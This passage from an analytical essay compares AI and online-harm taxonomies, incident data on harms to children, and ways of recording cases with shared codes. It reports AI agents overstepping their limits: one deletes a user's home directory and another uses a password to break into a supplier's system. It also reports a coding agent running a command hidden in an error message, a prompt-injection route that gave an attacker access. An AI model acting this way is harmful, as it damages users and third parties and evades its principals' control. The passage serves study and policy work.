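There was too little public training data on child sexual exploitation or weapons to give either its own class. They combined hate and defamation because both attack an identifiable target and so have similar features. They left out elections and disinformation because they considered that part of the standard unstable, and they left prompt injection to separate research.

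Cruz Filho and colleagues call the conversion back to the 12 hazards "lossy but consistent". Suppose the classifier flags 300 messages as sexual content. Some may be lawful pornography and others CSAM that the company has to report, and nobody can recover the split from the total. Under the class description, CSAM always gets maximum severity, but the classifier outputs only class codes and scores. Merging the three hazards is defensible in a filter that blocks them all anyway, but it would be a serious mistake in a transparency report.

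*BELLS-O* rejected the existing taxonomies it considered adopting. Some had more than 50 categories, which was too many for its purpose, and others were not exhaustive enough. Some had several categories for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment together in one. Most were also meant for training models, whereas *BELLS-O* needed one for evaluating them. It also needed a balanced list because its test of requests has 100 harmful examples in each category, so an uneven list would have made the test uneven.

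Their solution was a new list of 11 categories. Each team that reasons this way is right about its own needs, but it adds another scheme for everyone else to translate. Teams can avoid this by storing cases in more detail than any one team needs and letting each team group them as it likes. Detailed records are easy to group, but splitting a merged category requires going back to the cases.

### Harms that the lists miss

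Detailed records help only if the vocabulary has terms for the harms people experience. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from complaints on Reddit. The team, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 that concerned harm from AI.

The model then extracted short concepts from each post, such as "API token leaks", and merged duplicates in batches of 200. The researchers had it arrange the 20,000 most common merged concepts in two levels, without showing it any existing taxonomy. It produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and a final step assigned each post to all that applied.

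Two researchers compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the centralisation of power. It also had harms that MIT's lacks:

- pay algorithms that gig workers find deceptive or unpredictable
- products that use people's data to train models without their consent
- extra work for staff whose employers adopt AI too early
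- grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion

The grief category complicates the companion chatbot case because a company that shuts down a harmful chatbot to protect teenagers may hurt some of the people who depend on it. A scheme that treats removal only as a remedy has no category for this harm.

Reddit users also complained about moderation itself, and one of the 12 categories covers wrongful account bans, the removal of harmless content and the lack of any human to appeal to. Trust and safety lists seldom include harm caused by moderation, although someone who loses an account she uses for work is harmed. The DSA partly covers this kind of harm under fundamental rights.

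The agent case closely resembles those in the category for runaway agents. In one post, a user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another, a coding agent hit an installation error and ran a command hidden in the error message, which gave an attacker access to the user's computer. Rowe and colleagues found that people worried both about what an agent could do and about whether they could tell what it had done.

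These figures measure complaints, not how often each harm occurs. Ordinary frustration accounts for 45% of the posts, compared with 14% for psychological distress. The researchers checked a sample of 50 posts that the model had selected and found that only 70% concerned AI harm, so perhaps 170,000 of the 575,000 posts do not. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Child sexual abuse, hate speech and terrorism, which trust and safety teams have worked on for decades, appear in none of the 47 subcategory names. A common typology can't be based on complaints alone, because children rarely file them and offenders don't report their own offenses.

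Jiao and colleagues looked specifically for harms to children. They compiled 1,331 publicly reported incidents: 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, two annotators recorded one harm to an individual, one harm to a wider group and the failure that contributed most directly.

Harm to dignity and identity was the most common individual harm, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm followed with 409, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The failures were more surprising:

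| What went wrong | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

A benchmark of chatbot answers mainly tests for faults in the model. On these figures, most reported harm to children has another immediate cause, such as a company that offers an adult product to thirteen-year-olds. The harmed child may not be a user. At a school in Almendralejo in Spain, students used a nudification app on photographs of their classmates, and no age check on the app's users would have protected the girls in the pictures. In another case, which no moderator would have a category for, a weapons detector at an American school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

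Annotators' agreement on 150 incidents, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, which supports only tentative conclusions. Annotators had most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and a breach of social norms from a breach of regulations. Each of these pairs belongs to a single row of the table, so the totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories. The incidents come largely from news reports, which cover sudden and shocking events, such as a fake nude spreading through a school, more often than gradual ones, such as a child slowly ceasing to see her friends.

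### Separate fields for separate facts

In all these cases, a single label has to express who acted, what they did, what they used, whom it hurt and whether it was legal. Each scheme's labels record only one or two of these facts, so a common typology should record each one separately.

Suppose a man in Leeds asks Grok on X to undress a photograph of a colleague on 3 January 2026, then shares the picture. A moderator could record the case like this:

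| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A user, with an AI system that made the image |
| Intent | Probably to humiliate her, in the moderator's judgement |
| Act | Requested, created and shared an image |
| Material | Synthetic sexual image of an identifiable person |
| Victim | An adult woman who did not use the chatbot and did not consent |
| Effect | Distress; two weeks off work |
| Severity | High on the company's own scale; 40,000 views before removal |
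| Legal status | Britain, 3 January 2026: illegal to share; the offence of creating or requesting such an image not yet in force |

Ofcom could file this record under intimate image abuse, a platform could report it under the DSA as cyber violence against women, and an AI developer could count it as misuse, without any of them adopting another's heading. If the victim were fifteen, changing one entry would move the case to CSAM. If the man had demanded money instead of posting the picture, the entry for the act would change and the case would become sexual extortion, whether or not she had taken the original photograph herself.

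The same fields can describe the other two cases. For the companion chatbot, the actors are an AI system and the company that designed it, the intent is "none known", and the act is a pattern of conversations over several months. The material field may be empty, because no single message was harmful. The record lists both dependence and self-harm as effects. For the break-in, the act is unauthorised access, the victim is the supplier, and the intent stays "unknown" until somebody finds out why the agent used the password.

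A common typology must allow "unknown" as a normal answer. Intent was often unclear in MIT's sources, and 112 of the 1,331 child incidents lacked enough detail to assign an individual harm. Moderators who are forced to choose will guess, and a guess about intent can harm the person they are judging. Fields should also accept several values, because recording only one harm per incident would leave out either the boy's death or his dependence.

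A common typology should be most cautious about standardising severity. Respondents to the eight-country Facebook survey disagreed substantially about which harms are worse, and a global score would mostly hide that disagreement. Organisations can instead share the facts behind a rating, such as the number of views and the victim's age, and name the scale they used.

A moderator who decides hundreds of cases a day won't have time to complete eight fields for each one, and spam doesn't need that much detail. For routine removals, recording the act and the material would be enough. All eight fields should be completed for serious cases and for samples that a company uses in its public reports.

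### Codes, definitions and a maintainer

The entries also need codes that stay the same when the wording changes. A permanent code for sexual material would have let researchers track the number of pornography removals across the DSA's 2025 change of categories.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) provides codes of this sort. Its scheme combines 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques with 25 categories of harmful content. For example, goal hijacking is OB-001, and direct prompt injection, one way to achieve it, is AITech-1.1. Two teams can cite the same code even if they use different names for the attack.

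The first digit in AITech-1.1 refers to the objective, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several objectives. If they later decide that prompt injection belongs mainly under another one, they will have to change the code or leave it misleading. A common typology should avoid this flaw by using codes with no built-in meaning, which can stay the same when a technique is reclassified.

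Each code should have a general description, with local definitions attached. Britain could attach its statutory test for intimate image abuse to the codes "synthetic sexual image" and "shared without consent", and another country could attach a narrower test or none. INHOPE already does something like this for images of child abuse.

The technology for such a vocabulary exists. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two connected vocabularies that software can read. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines the types of fact in a record and how they relate, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies terms for those types. Each has a permanent web address and a free licence.

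AIRO separates a risk's source, its consequence (the direct outcome) and its impact on people, society or the environment. It also distinguishes an "AI user" from an "AI subject", the person a system affects. In one worked example, Uber's face recognition failed to recognise some drivers, especially those from ethnic minorities, and they lost their work. A program could search records in this form for incidents in which the person harmed was not the user, and would find both the Uber drivers and the girls in Almendralejo.

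VAIR, however, has few terms for harms. Its 402 terms include 118 purposes for which people use AI but only five kinds of impact. It is designed around the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and leaves out the separate rules for general-purpose models. It could provide the structure of a common typology, but trust and safety would have to supply most of the terms for harms.

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, maintains the two vocabularies as part of its Data Privacy Vocabulary. The group reviews changes by consensus, which gives users some protection if the original researchers move on. Few people use the W3C version so far. Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of the 63 works they examined that cite AIRO had reused it, but only two had used the W3C version. IBM is among the users. The prominent examples they discuss do not include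 a social media platform or a child-protection hotline.

The maintainer of a common typology would also need people who handle cases. W3C's group knows how to publish a vocabulary, while hotline staff and moderators know when two terms that look alike lead to different duties. The Luxembourg guidelines and INHOPE's schema owe much of their success to maintainers with this casework experience.

### Classifiers that read any policy

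Software can now apply whatever rules a company writes, which may make all this effort look unnecessary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges a message against a written policy supplied with it. A company that discovers a new scam can describe it in a paragraph and start filtering within hours, without waiting for a committee to approve a code.

For enforcement, the argument is largely right. *BELLS-O* compared 33 supervision systems, including general-purpose models that all received the same prompt. The best general-purpose models did as well on harmful content as the best specialised classifiers, and the leading systems detected 93% to 96% of it. The specialised systems were about five times faster. The samples were unambiguous by design, so harder cases might show larger differences between the systems. Still, a company doesn't need a purpose-built classifier for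 each category, and a dating app and a children's game shouldn't have to enforce the same list.

Companies' reports, however, are hard to compare when their policies differ. Suppose two image services each receive 1,000 sexualised pictures, of which 300 show nudity and 700 show swimwear. The first company's policy covers both kinds, and the second's covers only nudity. Even with flawless classifiers, the first would report 1,000 violations and the second 300, and a newspaper would conclude that the problem is three times as bad on the first service. Better classifiers can't remove this difference because it comes from the policies.

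Evaluators have the same problem. Cruz Filho and colleagues could not compare their classifier directly with several rivals, which used different hazard categories. They argue that verdicts from an ad hoc taxonomy cannot be compared across systems or cited. *BELLS-O* could compare 33 systems only after fixing 11 categories and gathering examples for each, so even the evidence that flexible classifiers work well depends on a fixed list.

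With flexible classifiers, a regulator could write one policy and run it on every company's public posts, which might be better than trusting the companies' own labels. This approach fails when nobody can lawfully share the material, as with CSAM, when a company has deleted a private conversation, or when the relevant facts were never in the content. A classifier can't detect from the picture of the woman in Leeds that she missed two weeks of work, and the agent that entered the supplier's system posted nothing to classify.

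The two approaches work better together. A company can write its own policy, let a classifier enforce it, and have the same model propose common codes for the cases it reports. When the maintainer revises a code, the model can recode the stored cases, which would take clerks months. People would still have to check samples. In the Reddit study, 89% of the model's labels were correct, but the two researchers who checked them agreed on only 72% of the posts before they resolved their disagreements.
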